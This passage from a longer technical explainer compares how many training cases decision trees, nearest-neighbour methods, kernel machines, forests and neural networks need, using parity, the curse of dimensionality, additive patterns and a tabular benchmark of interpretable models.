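Equivalently, the tree needs at least 2^d(1 − 2ε) training cases to reach an error rate of ε. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 strings, so an error rate of 10% requires about 839,000 cases, or 80% of them. With 10,000 cases the error rate is at least 49.5%, hardly better than guessing. At best, each training string lets the tree predict the answer for that string, but it doesn't help with any other.

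The same thing happens with numerical features. Suppose there are ten features, each with four intervals, and the answer flips whenever one feature moves to its next interval, like the colours on a chessboard. This gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells. Bengio, Delalleau and Simard show that a tree needs a leaf for every cell to reproduce such a pattern. By Lyu and colleagues' count, even a tree with a 25% error rate needs over half a million leaves.

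These bounds assume the best possible splits, and the usual greedy algorithm can do much worse. Lyu and colleagues point out that on uniform parity data the first splits bring no improvement, because both sides of any cut are still half even and half odd. This matters most when only a few of the bits count. The parity of three bits out of 20 needs only eight leaves, but no split brings any improvement until the algorithm has happened to split on two of those three bits.

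### Nearest neighbours on the parity function

Suppose a 1-NN model has seen every three-bit string except 101, which is even.

| Strings | Bits that differ from 101 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 001, 100, 111 | 1 | odd |
| 000, 011, 110 | 2 | even |
| 010 | 3 | odd |

All three nearest neighbours are labelled "odd", which is the wrong answer here, so 1-NN predicts "odd". A larger k doesn't help, because "odd" still wins the vote by 3 to 0 with k = 3, 3 to 2 with k = 5 and 4 to 3 with k = 7.

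On parity with any number of bits, 1-NN makes at least one mistake unless it has seen every string. If a string is missing, we can reach it from a recorded string by flipping one bit at a time. The first missing string on that path is one bit away from a recorded string, so its nearest neighbours all differ from it by exactly one bit and have the opposite answer.

In a larger test, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*) trained a support vector machine, a type of kernel machine, on 4,000 of the 32,768 15-bit strings, with settings that made it behave much like 1-NN. It was wrong on 90% of 20,000 new strings, because nearly 90% of them were one bit away from the nearest training string.

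Reversing every prediction would have worked very well here, but only because the training strings were so densely packed. Strings that differ in two bits have the same parity, so a sparser training set can make 1-NN look good. With 13,000 random training strings of 20 bits, the nearest one is two bits away for about 71% of new strings, so 1-NN should be right about 71% of the time. No tree with 13,000 cases can be right more than 51% of the time, so the tree's error bound doesn't carry over to k-NN. Even so, 1-NN hasn't learned parity, since with ten times as many cases it would be wrong on over 90% of new strings.

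### Kernel machines and freely placed centres

A Gaussian kernel machine places a bump over each training case it uses and adds the bumps up:

prediction for x = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

Here K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²), which is 1 at the training case xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly when the width σ is larger. The algorithm chooses the constant b and the coefficients α, which can be negative. For a yes/no question, the sign of the sum gives the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that k-NN has the same form, with the outcomes as coefficients and the case weights in place of K. Unlike k-NN, a kernel machine can adjust its coefficients, so one might hope that it needs fewer cases.

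In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux prove that a kernel machine using Gaussian bumps of equal width, centred on bit strings, needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps to compute the parity of every d-bit string correctly. For 20 bits, the minimum is 524,288.

The proof first shows by induction that a machine with no constant b needs a positive coefficient for every even string and a negative one for every odd string. The one-bit case is easy to check. With d bits, take two strings that differ only in the last bit, and call their coefficients α₀ (last bit 0) and α₁ (last bit 1). For any input ending in 0, the second string is one bit further away than the first, which multiplies its bump by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1, so the two act like one centre with coefficient α₀ + γα₁. For inputs ending in 1, they act like one centre with coefficient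 α₁ + γα₀. Each half of the inputs is a parity problem with one bit fewer, and the answers in the second half are reversed, so these two combined coefficients must have opposite signs. That is possible only if α₀ and α₁ have opposite signs, with the even string's coefficient positive.

The proof then adds the constant b. Every string has the same number of other strings at any given distance, so giving all strings the same coefficient produces the same total at every string. Including b therefore has the same effect as adding one fixed number to every coefficient. If the machine used fewer than half the strings, at least one even string and one odd string would have a coefficient of zero. Adding the fixed number would give both the same coefficient, which contradicts the first part of the proof.

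Centres on exactly half the strings are enough, for example with a bump on each even string and a negative constant. But if the centres can lie anywhere, d + 1 are enough. Bengio and colleagues place them at equal steps along the line from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string, with alternating signs. A string with i ones is closest to centre number i (counting from 0), so it gets the right sign if the bumps are narrow enough.

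This reduces the number of centres for 20 bits from 524,288 to 21, but most of the 21 are not possible cases. With three bits, for example, the second centre is at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which cannot match any record because each bit must be 0 or 1. Choosing these centres also requires knowing that only the number of ones matters, and Bengio and colleagues give no method for discovering this from data.

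A model can need many examples even when the data has few features. Bengio and colleagues also show that if a straight line crosses the boundary between two classes m times, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least m/2 centres to reproduce that boundary. For example, a wavy boundary in two dimensions that crosses a line 19 times requires at least 10 centres. They add that a simpler boundary may be good enough if most cases lie far from the waves. The number of features does, however, affect how fast k-NN improves with more data.

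### Why trees meet the limit too

k-NN with an ordinary distance is local, which means that each prediction depends on cases a short distance away. A tree isn't local in this sense. The leaf for houses below 85 square metres would include houses of every age and in every district, however far apart they are on those features. If an answer depended on just one bit out of 20, a tree could ask about that bit and stop, and its two leaves would cover a million strings correctly. k-NN would measure distance over all 20 bits, 19 of them irrelevant.

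After a split, a tree algorithm learns each side separately, using only the examples that fall on that side. This is a problem for parity, where the best subtree for strings that start with 1 is the same as the one for strings that start with 0, with every answer reversed. A person who had worked out one subtree could immediately write down the other, but the algorithm needs examples of both.

### Sums of trees

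Adding trees together lets different regions share training cases. If D, the large central house among the four in the boosting example, is missing from the records, boosting with many one-split trees still approaches a prediction of B + C − A = 180 + 200 − 120 = 260 thousand for a large central house. That is 40 thousand below D's actual price of 300 thousand, but a single tree couldn't predict more than 200 thousand.

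The number of regions grows very fast with the number of trees. Twenty trees that each split once, on a different yes/no feature, have 40 leaves in total but divide the input space into 2^20 (1,048,576) regions. If the first tree adds 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4 and so on, every region gets a different prediction. Each leaf can still hold half the training cases. This is why Bengio, Delalleau and Simard recommend forests or deeper models over single trees.

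But the number of regions is a poor guide to which patterns the sum can learn. Forty leaf values determine a million predictions, so most combinations of predictions are impossible. A single tree with four leaves can represent the parity of two bits, but a sum of one-split trees cannot, however many trees it has. Such a sum always has the form g(first bit) + h(second bit). The predictions for 00 and 11 therefore have the same total as those for 01 and 10, because each total contains both values of g and both values of h. Parity would require the predictions for 00 and 11 to be above some cut-off and those for 01 and 10 to be below it, which would make the first total larger.

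Deeper trees can compute parity, but combining them by majority vote doesn't reduce the total number of leaves needed. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a forest needs at least 2^d leaves in total to get every d-bit string right. Each string needs at least one more right vote than wrong votes. A leaf with several strings gives as many wrong votes as right ones, and a leaf with one string adds at most one right vote. For 20 bits the forest needs over a million leaves, as many as a single tree. The trees share training cases, so this bound doesn't directly give the number of cases the forest needs. Sums of trees help a great deal with patterns made of parts that add up, as house prices roughly are, but parity is not such a pattern.

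Stacking trees works much better than adding them. In what Lyu and colleagues call a deep tree, each tree receives the previous tree's output as an extra feature. The first tree outputs whether the first bit is odd or even, and each later tree flips the previous output if the next bit is 1. Computing the parity of 20 bits this way takes 78 leaves. The last tree has four leaves, each covering a quarter of all strings. The training cases in each of these leaves share only their last bit and the parity of their other bits, so they are almost worthless as an example-based explanation.

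Lyu and colleagues also trained these models on a checkerboard pattern with eight features of four values each. Four stacked trees reached 99% accuracy with 63 leaves in total, while a forest of 19 trees needed 51,972. However, the researchers had to choose an uneven distribution of inputs so that the greedy algorithm could find useful splits. By their formula, the eighth feature had the same value in 99.9% of cases, so most of the board contained almost no data. The simulation confirms that stacking can save leaves, but it provides little evidence about learning from ordinary data.

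### Distributed representations

Bengio, Delalleau and Simard propose a general remedy, a distributed representation, which describes each input by several properties that can occur in any combination. The model learns each property from all the cases that have it. While a single tree assigns a case to one leaf, a sum of trees assigns it to one leaf in every tree, and the combination of leaves identifies the region.

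Bengio and LeCun give the example of images in which two small shapes appear on a white background, each in any of D positions. A model that compares whole images with stored templates needs a template for each combination of positions, which is a million templates if D is 1,000. A model with a separate detector for each shape in each position needs 2,000 detectors, and it can recognise combinations that never appeared in training.

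Neural networks use distributed representations. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is r(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If s is the number of ones in a string, the sum

r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − 2r(s − 3) + …

gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s goes up from 0, which is parity. It needs one unit per bit, so 20 units handle all 1,048,576 strings. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) contains a proof that d such units in a single layer can compute the parity of up to d bits.

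### Whether neural networks learn parity

A network that computes parity exists, but training may not find it. Parity can be learned from very few cases with the right method, so the amount of data is not the obstacle. Suppose we know that the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of three bits. If 100 is labelled odd, the first bit is in the subset. If 110 is also odd, the second bit is not. If 011 is odd too, the third bit must be. These three cases determine the answer for all eight strings. In general, each case gives one equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. With 20 bits, 30 random cases would almost always be enough, compared with the 839,000 that a tree needs for an error rate of 10%.

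This method works only because it assumes that the answer is a parity. It also needs clean data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats parity with errors in the recorded answers as a separate and much harder problem.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with a small amount of noise cannot learn a randomly chosen parity function in a reasonable number of steps. This result left open whether networks could learn the parity of all d bits, because that is a single fixed function rather than a randomly chosen one.

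Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that networks with one hidden layer, trained in a standard way, can learn parity only if the number of training steps or the size of the network grows exponentially with the number of bits. At nearly all random starting points, small changes to the weights make almost no difference to how well the network matches parity, so the weights drift at random. The theorem covers a simplified error measure and gradient descent with added noise. Its constants are large, so in typical settings it applies only to parities of hundreds of bits.

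Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network can learn the parity of all the bits efficiently if each starting weight is +1 or −1 at random, but not if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, as is common. They also write the bits as +1 and −1, so a unit's weighted sum depends only on how many bits disagree with its weights. Whether this number is odd or even gives the string's parity, up to a fixed reversal for each unit, so the information is present before training and the network only has to learn how to read it.

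In experiments with 50 bits, networks with these special starting weights learned parity, but accuracy fell as Abbe and colleagues added more random variation to the weights. Networks with starting weights chosen from −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed. There are about 10^15 strings of 50 bits, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The successful networks were therefore not subject to the limit on trees, but their starting weights suited parity unusually well.

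Another recent proof suggests that flatness is a large part of the problem. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs. When these networks are trained on parity, the loss has no false minima where training could get trapped. But at a half-learned state, the loss can be so flat that no method using fewer than n/2 derivatives can detect a way down, where n is the number of bits.

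Networks do better when only a few bits matter. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), methods that rely on averages over the data need on the order of d^(k−1) cases to learn the parity of k relevant bits among d. For three bits out of 20, this is 400 cases, ignoring constants. Revealing one of the three bits leaves a two-bit parity, which takes about 20. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes how gradient descent can gradually strengthen the relevant bits while performance barely changes for a long period. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can provably learn parities of a few bits, either by reinforcement learning or from worked examples.

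Parity of all the bits is a poor argument for replacing trees with ordinary neural networks, because those networks usually fail on it too. Parity of a few bits is a better argument, because gradient descent can find the relevant bits from a moderate number of cases, while a greedy tree has nothing to guide its first splits.

### Whether parity is a fair test

Hardly anyone needs to predict parity, and Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is a toy problem. They reply that parity extends to a smooth function of the sum of continuous features, so the difficulty isn't limited to strings of bits. Bengio and LeCun add that real images also vary a lot. When a letter W moves sideways across a picture, a pixel in the lower half goes from white to black and back four times. A U and an O in the same place share more pixels than two copies of a U placed a few pixels apart.

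The reply is convincing for raw images, where a small shift changes many pixels without changing the letter. It is much weaker for house prices, because an extra square metre rarely turns a cheap house into an expensive one. Bengio and LeCun accept that many functions of many features are smooth enough for methods like k-NN to work well. The proofs don't show how often real tables of data look like a checkerboard, so that has to be checked with accuracy tests.

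The difficulty also depends on the model's features. If 1-NN's only feature is the number of ones, 21 training strings, one for each count from 0 to 20, are enough to classify all 1,048,576 strings correctly. Each prediction comes from a single training string with the same number of ones, which anyone can check by counting.

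## Proofs on dimension, distance and additive patterns

Most real patterns are smoother than parity. Similar houses, for example, usually sell for similar prices. k-NN has strong guarantees for such patterns if there is enough data, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Guarantees with unlimited data

Cover and Hart proved that 1-NN errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. For example, suppose 90% of houses of a certain description sell within a month. The best rule always predicts that a new one will too, and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new house, so it also has a 90% chance of having sold within a month. 1-NN is wrong when the two outcomes differ, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. With more neighbours, the limiting error rate falls to 12.2% for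 k = 3 and 10.7% for k = 5.

Cover and Hart needed some conditions on how the cases are distributed to prove their inequality. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs without those conditions, one of them by Charles Stone.

Stone also proved a more general theorem in 1977, which *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues, 1994) strengthened. If k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, the error of k-NN approaches the lowest possible error, whatever the pattern and however the cases are distributed. A growing k averages out the noise, and a shrinking k/n brings the neighbours closer. The theorem also covers other weighted averages if, apart from technical conditions, the effective number of neighbours grows without limit and the total weight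 of cases beyond any fixed distance shrinks to zero. It doesn't cover ordinary trees, because they use the outcomes to choose their leaves.

When the outcome is a noisy number, the condition that k must grow conflicts with keeping explanations short, because predictions from a few neighbours stay less accurate than the best possible ones however much data there is. For example, 3-NN's squared error stays a third above the minimum even with unlimited data, since the average of three outcomes still has a third of the noise variance of a single outcome.

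### The cost of extra features

Stone's theorem doesn't give the number of cases needed. To estimate it, suppose we predict by averaging the outcomes of all cases within a distance h of the new one, and the cases are spread evenly over d features.

1. The number of cases within this distance is proportional to nh^d. Averaging them leaves a squared error from noise proportional to 1/(nh^d).
2. The cases are not exactly at the new point, which adds a second error. If the pattern is smooth, the errors on opposite sides largely cancel, and what remains is proportional to h². Its square is proportional to h⁴.
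3. A larger h reduces the error from noise and increases the error from distance. The best compromise makes them about equal, so 1/(nh^d) = h⁴, which gives h = n^(−1/(4+d)).
4. The total squared error is then proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)).

Bengio and colleagues use this formula to estimate that a model with d features needs about n₁^((4+d)/5) cases to match the accuracy of one with a single feature and n₁ cases. If n₁ is 100 and d is 11, the model needs about a million cases (100³).

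The cancellation in step 2 requires a smooth pattern. If we know only that the outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance (a Lipschitz pattern), the squared error from distance is proportional to h², and the total error falls more slowly, as n^(−2/(2+d)). The table shows how many cases are needed to match the error of 100 cases with one feature, ignoring constants.

| Features | Smooth pattern | Lipschitz pattern |
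|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 | 464 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| 11 | 1,000,000 | 464,000,000 |

The reason is that neighbourhoods have to become very wide to contain any cases. With one evenly spread feature, an interval covering 1% of the range contains 1% of the cases. With eleven such features, a box containing 1% of the cases must cover 66% of the range of each. A house in that box could differ from the new one by a third of the full range in every feature, including size and age, and still count among its closest comparisons.

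k-NN is not to blame for this. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proves that no method can improve on the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) for all Lipschitz patterns. A method can do better only by assuming something more about the pattern, and it will do worse if the assumption is wrong.

The same calculation gives the best number of neighbours. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) shows that k should grow as n^(2/(2+d)) for Lipschitz patterns. With a million cases, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 neighbours for one feature and about 8 for eleven. Neither set makes a good explanation, because the 10,000 neighbours are very similar to the new case but too many to read, while the 8 are few enough to read but may not be similar to it at all.

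### When every case is almost equally far away

With many features, even the ranking of neighbours becomes fragile. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each of the d features. If the features vary independently on similar scales, the sum's average grows in proportion to d, but its spread grows only in proportion to √d. As d increases, the differences between distances therefore shrink relative to the distances themselves.

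Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove that under broad conditions the distance to the nearest case approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of features grows. In their experiments this could happen with as few as 10 to 15 features. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the theorem is easy to misread, because the gap between the nearest and farthest cases shrinks relative to the growing distance to the nearest case, but need not itself shrink to zero.

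Among 10,000 training cases with 3 independent, normally distributed features, the farthest case is typically about fifty times as far away as the nearest. With 300 such features, the farthest is only about 30% farther away than the nearest, and about fifty other cases are at most 5% farther away.

One of these cases is still the most similar, but this tells a person very little when fifty others are nearly as similar. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that a small amount of noise is then likely to change which points are closest. Remeasuring a house's floor area could replace the whole list of comparable sales, even if the predicted price hardly changed. Someone who disputed the prediction by challenging one of the sales would be arguing about a case that was included almost by chance.

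A simple precaution is to show the nearest case's distance next to that of a typical case. If the two distances are nearly equal, the "most similar" case isn't especially similar. Beyer and colleagues also found high-dimensional data in which the distances clearly differ. For example, a near-duplicate of the new case is much closer than a typical case, however many features there are.

### Hubs

If we list each training case's k nearest neighbours among the other cases, a case appears in k lists on average, but the appearances can be very unevenly distributed. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call this unevenness hubness and study it as an aspect of the curse of dimensionality. A hub is a case that appears in far more lists than usual. Antihubs are cases that never appear in any list (*scikit-hubness*, 2019).

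With one feature, a case can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. With two features the maximum is six, and it grows exponentially as more are added. Cases near the centre of the data benefit most. For any training case,

average squared distance from a random new case = squared distance of the training case from the mean + total variance of the new cases

The second term is the same for every training case, so the ones closest to the mean are also closest to new cases on average. With few features this matters little, because most new cases have a training case very near them. With many features, no training case is very near, and being slightly closer to the mean can decide which one ranks first. According to *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018), neighbour lists then often contain the same hubs regardless of the new case.

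In house price data, a hub might be a house that is average in every respect. It could appear as a comparable sale for both a tall narrow townhouse and a remote farmhouse, only because neither has close matches. Each list would accurately report the calculation, but readers would learn more about the hub from its presence than about the house being valued. A typing error in the hub's price would also affect many predictions, while nobody would notice an error in an antihub's price. *scikit-hubness* mentions odd music recommendations as one practical consequence of hubs.

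A tree can't have hubs of this kind, because each training case's weights add up to 1 across the predictions for all training cases, as they do in boosting. The same is true of a forest if every tree trains on all the cases.

### Intrinsic dimension

The main reply to these results is that real data rarely fill the space of their features. For example, a house's floor area, number of rooms and windows, heating bill and insured value tend to rise and fall together. If two underlying quantities determine eleven features, the cases lie on a two-dimensional surface within the eleven-dimensional space.

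Kpotufe defines this intrinsic dimension by counting cases. On a line, halving the radius of a neighbourhood halves the number of cases in it. On a flat surface, it leaves a quarter of them, and in a solid, an eighth. If halving the radius divides the number by 2^d, the data have dimension d at that spot, however many features the records contain. The dimension can vary from one part of the data to another. For example, houses on a new estate may differ only in size, while those in the old town differ in a dozen ways.

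For Lipschitz patterns, Kpotufe's bound on the squared error at a given point has the form

A/k + B(k/n)^(2/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension near that point, A depends mainly on the noise, and B depends on how steep the pattern is and how many cases lie nearby. The best k gives an error of about n^(−2/(2+d)), as if the irrelevant dimensions did not exist. In the Lipschitz column of the earlier table, going from eleven dimensions to two reduces the number of cases from 464 million to 464.

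k-NN achieves this without estimating the dimension, as *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) emphasises. The method uses only distances to nearby cases, and on a small enough scale these match distances along the surface. Even Bengio and colleagues, who are critical of local methods, accept that what counts is the dimension of the surface.

The best k depends on the unknown dimension, but Kpotufe gives a way to choose k separately for each new case. As k increases, the error from noise falls roughly as 1/k, while the distance to the kth neighbour grows. The procedure stops about where the squared distance equals the estimated noise level divided by k. Predictions tend to use more neighbours where the intrinsic dimension is low. The procedure nearly achieves the best possible convergence rate at every point.

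However, intrinsic dimension measures how the cases are arranged, not which features matter. Suppose someone adds ten random digits to each house's record. The digits have no effect on prices, but they vary independently, so the intrinsic dimension rises by ten and k-NN gets much worse. Removing irrelevant features, or learning a distance that ignores them, would solve the problem. The theorem also guarantees little when the pattern varies a lot along the surface, since B is then large.

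Other methods also adapt in this way. Kpotufe notes earlier proofs for some tree-based methods and kernel regression, and *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* cites similar results for neural networks. So the reply shows that k-NN can work well on data with many features, but it gives no reason to expect k-NN to outperform other methods.

### Trees on additive patterns

Trees can leave irrelevant features out of their questions, which is a clear advantage over k-NN. But a tree can be inefficient even on a very simple pattern, one in which each feature has its own separate effect and the effects add up:

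outcome = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₛ(xₛ) + noise

*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves that a tree's squared error on a smooth additive pattern cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where s is the number of features that matter. This is no better than the best rate for an arbitrary smooth pattern in s features, so the tree gains nothing from the pattern being additive. The best methods for additive patterns have an error of about s/n^(2/3), or s log(d/s)/n if that is larger, where d is the total number of features.

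We can see where the tree's rate comes from by counting leaves.

1. Each leaf needs its own average. Tan, Agarwal and Yu show that the resulting error from noise is proportional to L/n, where L is the number of leaves.
2. To predict well, a leaf must be narrow in all s features that matter. With L leaves, each can cover about L^(−1/s) of the range of each feature, which leaves a squared error proportional to L^(−2/s).
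3. The two errors are equal when L = n^(s/(s+2)), and the total is then proportional to n^(−2/(s+2)).

The proof treats a tree as lossy compression. The number of leaves is the size of the code, and the variation within leaves is the information lost.

The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error when there are 50 features in all. The k-NN row uses the general guarantee for Lipschitz patterns, with 50 features that vary independently.

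| Method | Error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods for additive patterns | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| Best single tree, 10 relevant features | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Best single tree, 20 relevant features | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much |
| k-NN | n^(−1/26) | 67 million times as much |

The bound applies even if someone who knows the true pattern chooses the leaves, so a better search for splits would not lower it. Tan, Agarwal and Yu attribute the bound to averaging within each leaf separately. Suppose a garage adds 20 thousand to the price of any house. A tree that has already split the houses into 100 groups by size and location must estimate the value of a garage 100 times, each time from one group's sales, while an additive model estimates it once from all the sales.

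The theorem covers "honest" trees, which use one set of cases to choose the splits and another to calculate the averages. Ordinary trees use the same cases for both. In simulations with 10 and 20 relevant features out of 50, honest trees grown by CART came close to the theoretical rates. Ordinary CART trees had larger errors, which fell at a similar rate. Forests' errors fell markedly faster, apparently because their differing leaves pool information across more cases, but still well short of the best rate for additive patterns.

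This is a dilemma for anyone who wants explanations by example. The comparable sales in a leaf are easy to understand because they are similar to the new house in every way that matters. But using an additive pattern efficiently means learning the value of a garage from houses that are otherwise nothing like the new one. In the earlier four-house boosting example, this gave one sale a negative weight. Tan, Agarwal and Yu suggest a milder remedy, hierarchical shrinkage, which pulls each leaf's average towards the averages of the larger groups that contain it. The prediction would still be an ordinary average of past prices, but with small weights on many more houses.

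A newer theorem is more favourable to forests. *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) proves that a forest very close to the standard kind achieves the best possible rate on a certain class of patterns. The class includes patterns in which different features matter in different places, such as when garages affect prices only in the suburbs and a building's age affects them only in the centre. Additive patterns that depend on a few features fall outside the class, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier bound. The theorem also assumes that greedy splits keep capturing a fixed share of the remaining pattern, which is not always true.

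### What greedy splitting misses

Suppose a large garden adds 20 thousand to the price of a house in the suburbs and takes 20 thousand off the price of one in the centre, where buyers would rather have parking. The two places have equally many houses and the same average price, half the houses in each have a large garden, and nothing else affects prices. A tree with four leaves could predict every price exactly. But splitting by garden alone does not reduce the error, because the two effects cancel, and splitting by location alone does not reduce it either, because the average prices are the same. This is equivalent to the parity of two bits, and *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* (2026) gives a version with numerical features.

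With only two features, the algorithm would soon split on one by chance and then find the other, but it probably wouldn't if there were also hundreds of irrelevant features. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, work out which patterns cause this problem when all features are yes/no and every combination is equally likely. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and write the pattern as a sum of products of features. Greedy splitting can work if the terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new feature, a condition called the merged-staircase property.

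| Pattern | New features in each term | Can greedy splitting find it? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | one, one | yes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | one, one, one | yes |
| x₁x₂ (garden and location) | two | no |
| x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | one, two | no |

When the condition holds, and the coefficients have no special values that make effects cancel, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 20 features to 400 roughly doubles it. When the condition fails, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features, because neither garden nor location has a visible effect until the tree has split on the other. Forests that use greedy splits have the same problem.

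A tree that minimised the error over all possible trees would need only logarithmic growth in both situations. The data are sufficient and a good tree exists, so the training method is at fault. The additive bound, by contrast, holds for any choice of splits. Searching all possible trees generally takes far too long.

Greedy splitting does only a little better when the missing feature has a weak overall effect. For the pattern αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with a small α, it needs at least on the order of 1/α² cases, which is 10,000 if α is 0.01. Neural networks can do better on some of these patterns, including x₁x₂, because gradient descent can learn the parity of a few bits.

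One practical remedy is to look further ahead. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* evaluates each possible split by growing ordinary subtrees below it, which can reduce the training error. It also presents a version that needs less computation and learns to predict how useful a split will be later. *CLARITree* (2026), which concerns trees with a linear formula in each leaf, proves that the error of a greedy tree can be any number of times larger than that of a tree built with look-ahead. In the proof's examples, splitting on distracting features gives a tiny improvement at every step, so the greedy algorithm uses all its splits on them. These examples are artificial, so they don't show how common the problem is.

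Greedy splitting also has trouble when there is no pattern to find. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) analyses data in which the true outcome is the same everywhere and only noise varies. The best-looking split then tends to separate a few cases at one end of a feature's range whose outcomes happened to be unusually high or low. *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) extends the result to weak patterns. The resulting leaf might contain just two houses, which would look like a very precise comparison even though they were grouped because of noise.

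Restricting the algorithm's choice of cuts solves this problem. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025) proves that, with such a restriction, trees similar to CART come within a logarithmic factor of the best rate for Lipschitz patterns. The minimum leaf size must grow as n^(2/(d+2)), like the best k in k-NN. With a million cases and two features, the minimum is about 1,000 cases per leaf, ignoring constants.

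## Accuracy tests on tabular data

Tabular data consists of rows with named features, such as a register of house sales. On such data, plain k-NN is much less accurate than boosted trees and neural networks, and small single trees probably are too. Both do better against other models that people consider interpretable, especially on yes/no outcomes.

### A benchmark of interpretable models

In *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 137 real datasets with a numerical outcome and seven methods on 79 real datasets with a yes/no outcome. Both groups of methods included k-NN and ordinary trees.

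They tuned each method on every dataset, trying up to 50 settings. For k-NN, they put the features on comparable scales and let k range from 3 to 100 or a fifth of the cases, whichever was smaller. Trees could have at most six splits on the way to a leaf, and fewer when the dataset had few features. With six features, for example, the limit was four.

Billa and colleagues scored predictions of numerical outcomes with R², which compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the average. They scored predictions of yes/no outcomes with F1, which is high only if the model identifies most of the real "yes" cases and few of its "yes" predictions are wrong. They then ranked the methods on each dataset, averaged the ranks, and tested which differences were statistically significant. The methods fell into three groups.

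| | Numerical outcomes | Yes/no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best | explainable boosting machine | explainable boosting machine |
| Middle | polynomial regression, additive neural network, symbolic regression | k-NN, ordinary trees, optimal trees, logistic regression, additive neural network |
| Lowest | k-NN, ordinary trees, linear models | naive Bayes |

The winner, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns a curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values. In this test it could also include terms for up to two pairs of features. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data.

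For numerical outcomes such as prices, k-NN and small trees were in the same group as linear regression. For yes/no outcomes, only the EBM was clearly better than k-NN and small trees.

The EBM's success also suggests that few real tables have checkerboard-like parity patterns. An EBM of this kind cannot represent the parity of even three features, yet it outperformed trees, which can. The results fit better with the theory that the patterns are additive, since single trees learn additive patterns inefficiently. Some of these datasets may still contain parity patterns that none of the methods found.

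### When k-NN and trees do well

Billa and colleagues also divided the numerical datasets into thirds by various properties and ranked the methods again within each third.

| Property of the dataset | Effect on k-NN and trees |
|---|---|
| More cases | both moved up the ranking |
| More features | k-NN moved down |
| Nearly linear pattern | both fell behind almost all the other methods, which performed about equally well |
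| No feature strongly related to the outcome | both beat the linear models |

On yes/no outcomes, k-NN again did better with more cases and worse with many features per case. Trees also did worse as the number of features grew. But these properties were of little use for choosing a method. When Billa and colleagues trained a forest to predict how hard a yes/no dataset would be from these properties, it explained only 28% of the variation. For most pairs of methods, it couldn't predict how much their performance would differ, so anyone with a yes/no problem has to try several methods on their own data.

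In a harder test on numerical outcomes, the models had to predict a quarter of the outcomes that had been left out of the training data, for example the most expensive quarter of houses. Ordinary trees and linear regression dropped in the ranking, while k-NN rose, but only because it did less badly than some of the other models. k-NN cannot extrapolate, so if the missing quarter is the most expensive one, it will underestimate the price of every house in it.

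### Comparison with boosted trees and neural networks

Billa and colleagues left out black-box models, but *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) includes them. It compares models on a public leaderboard, using 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053 candidates. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses.

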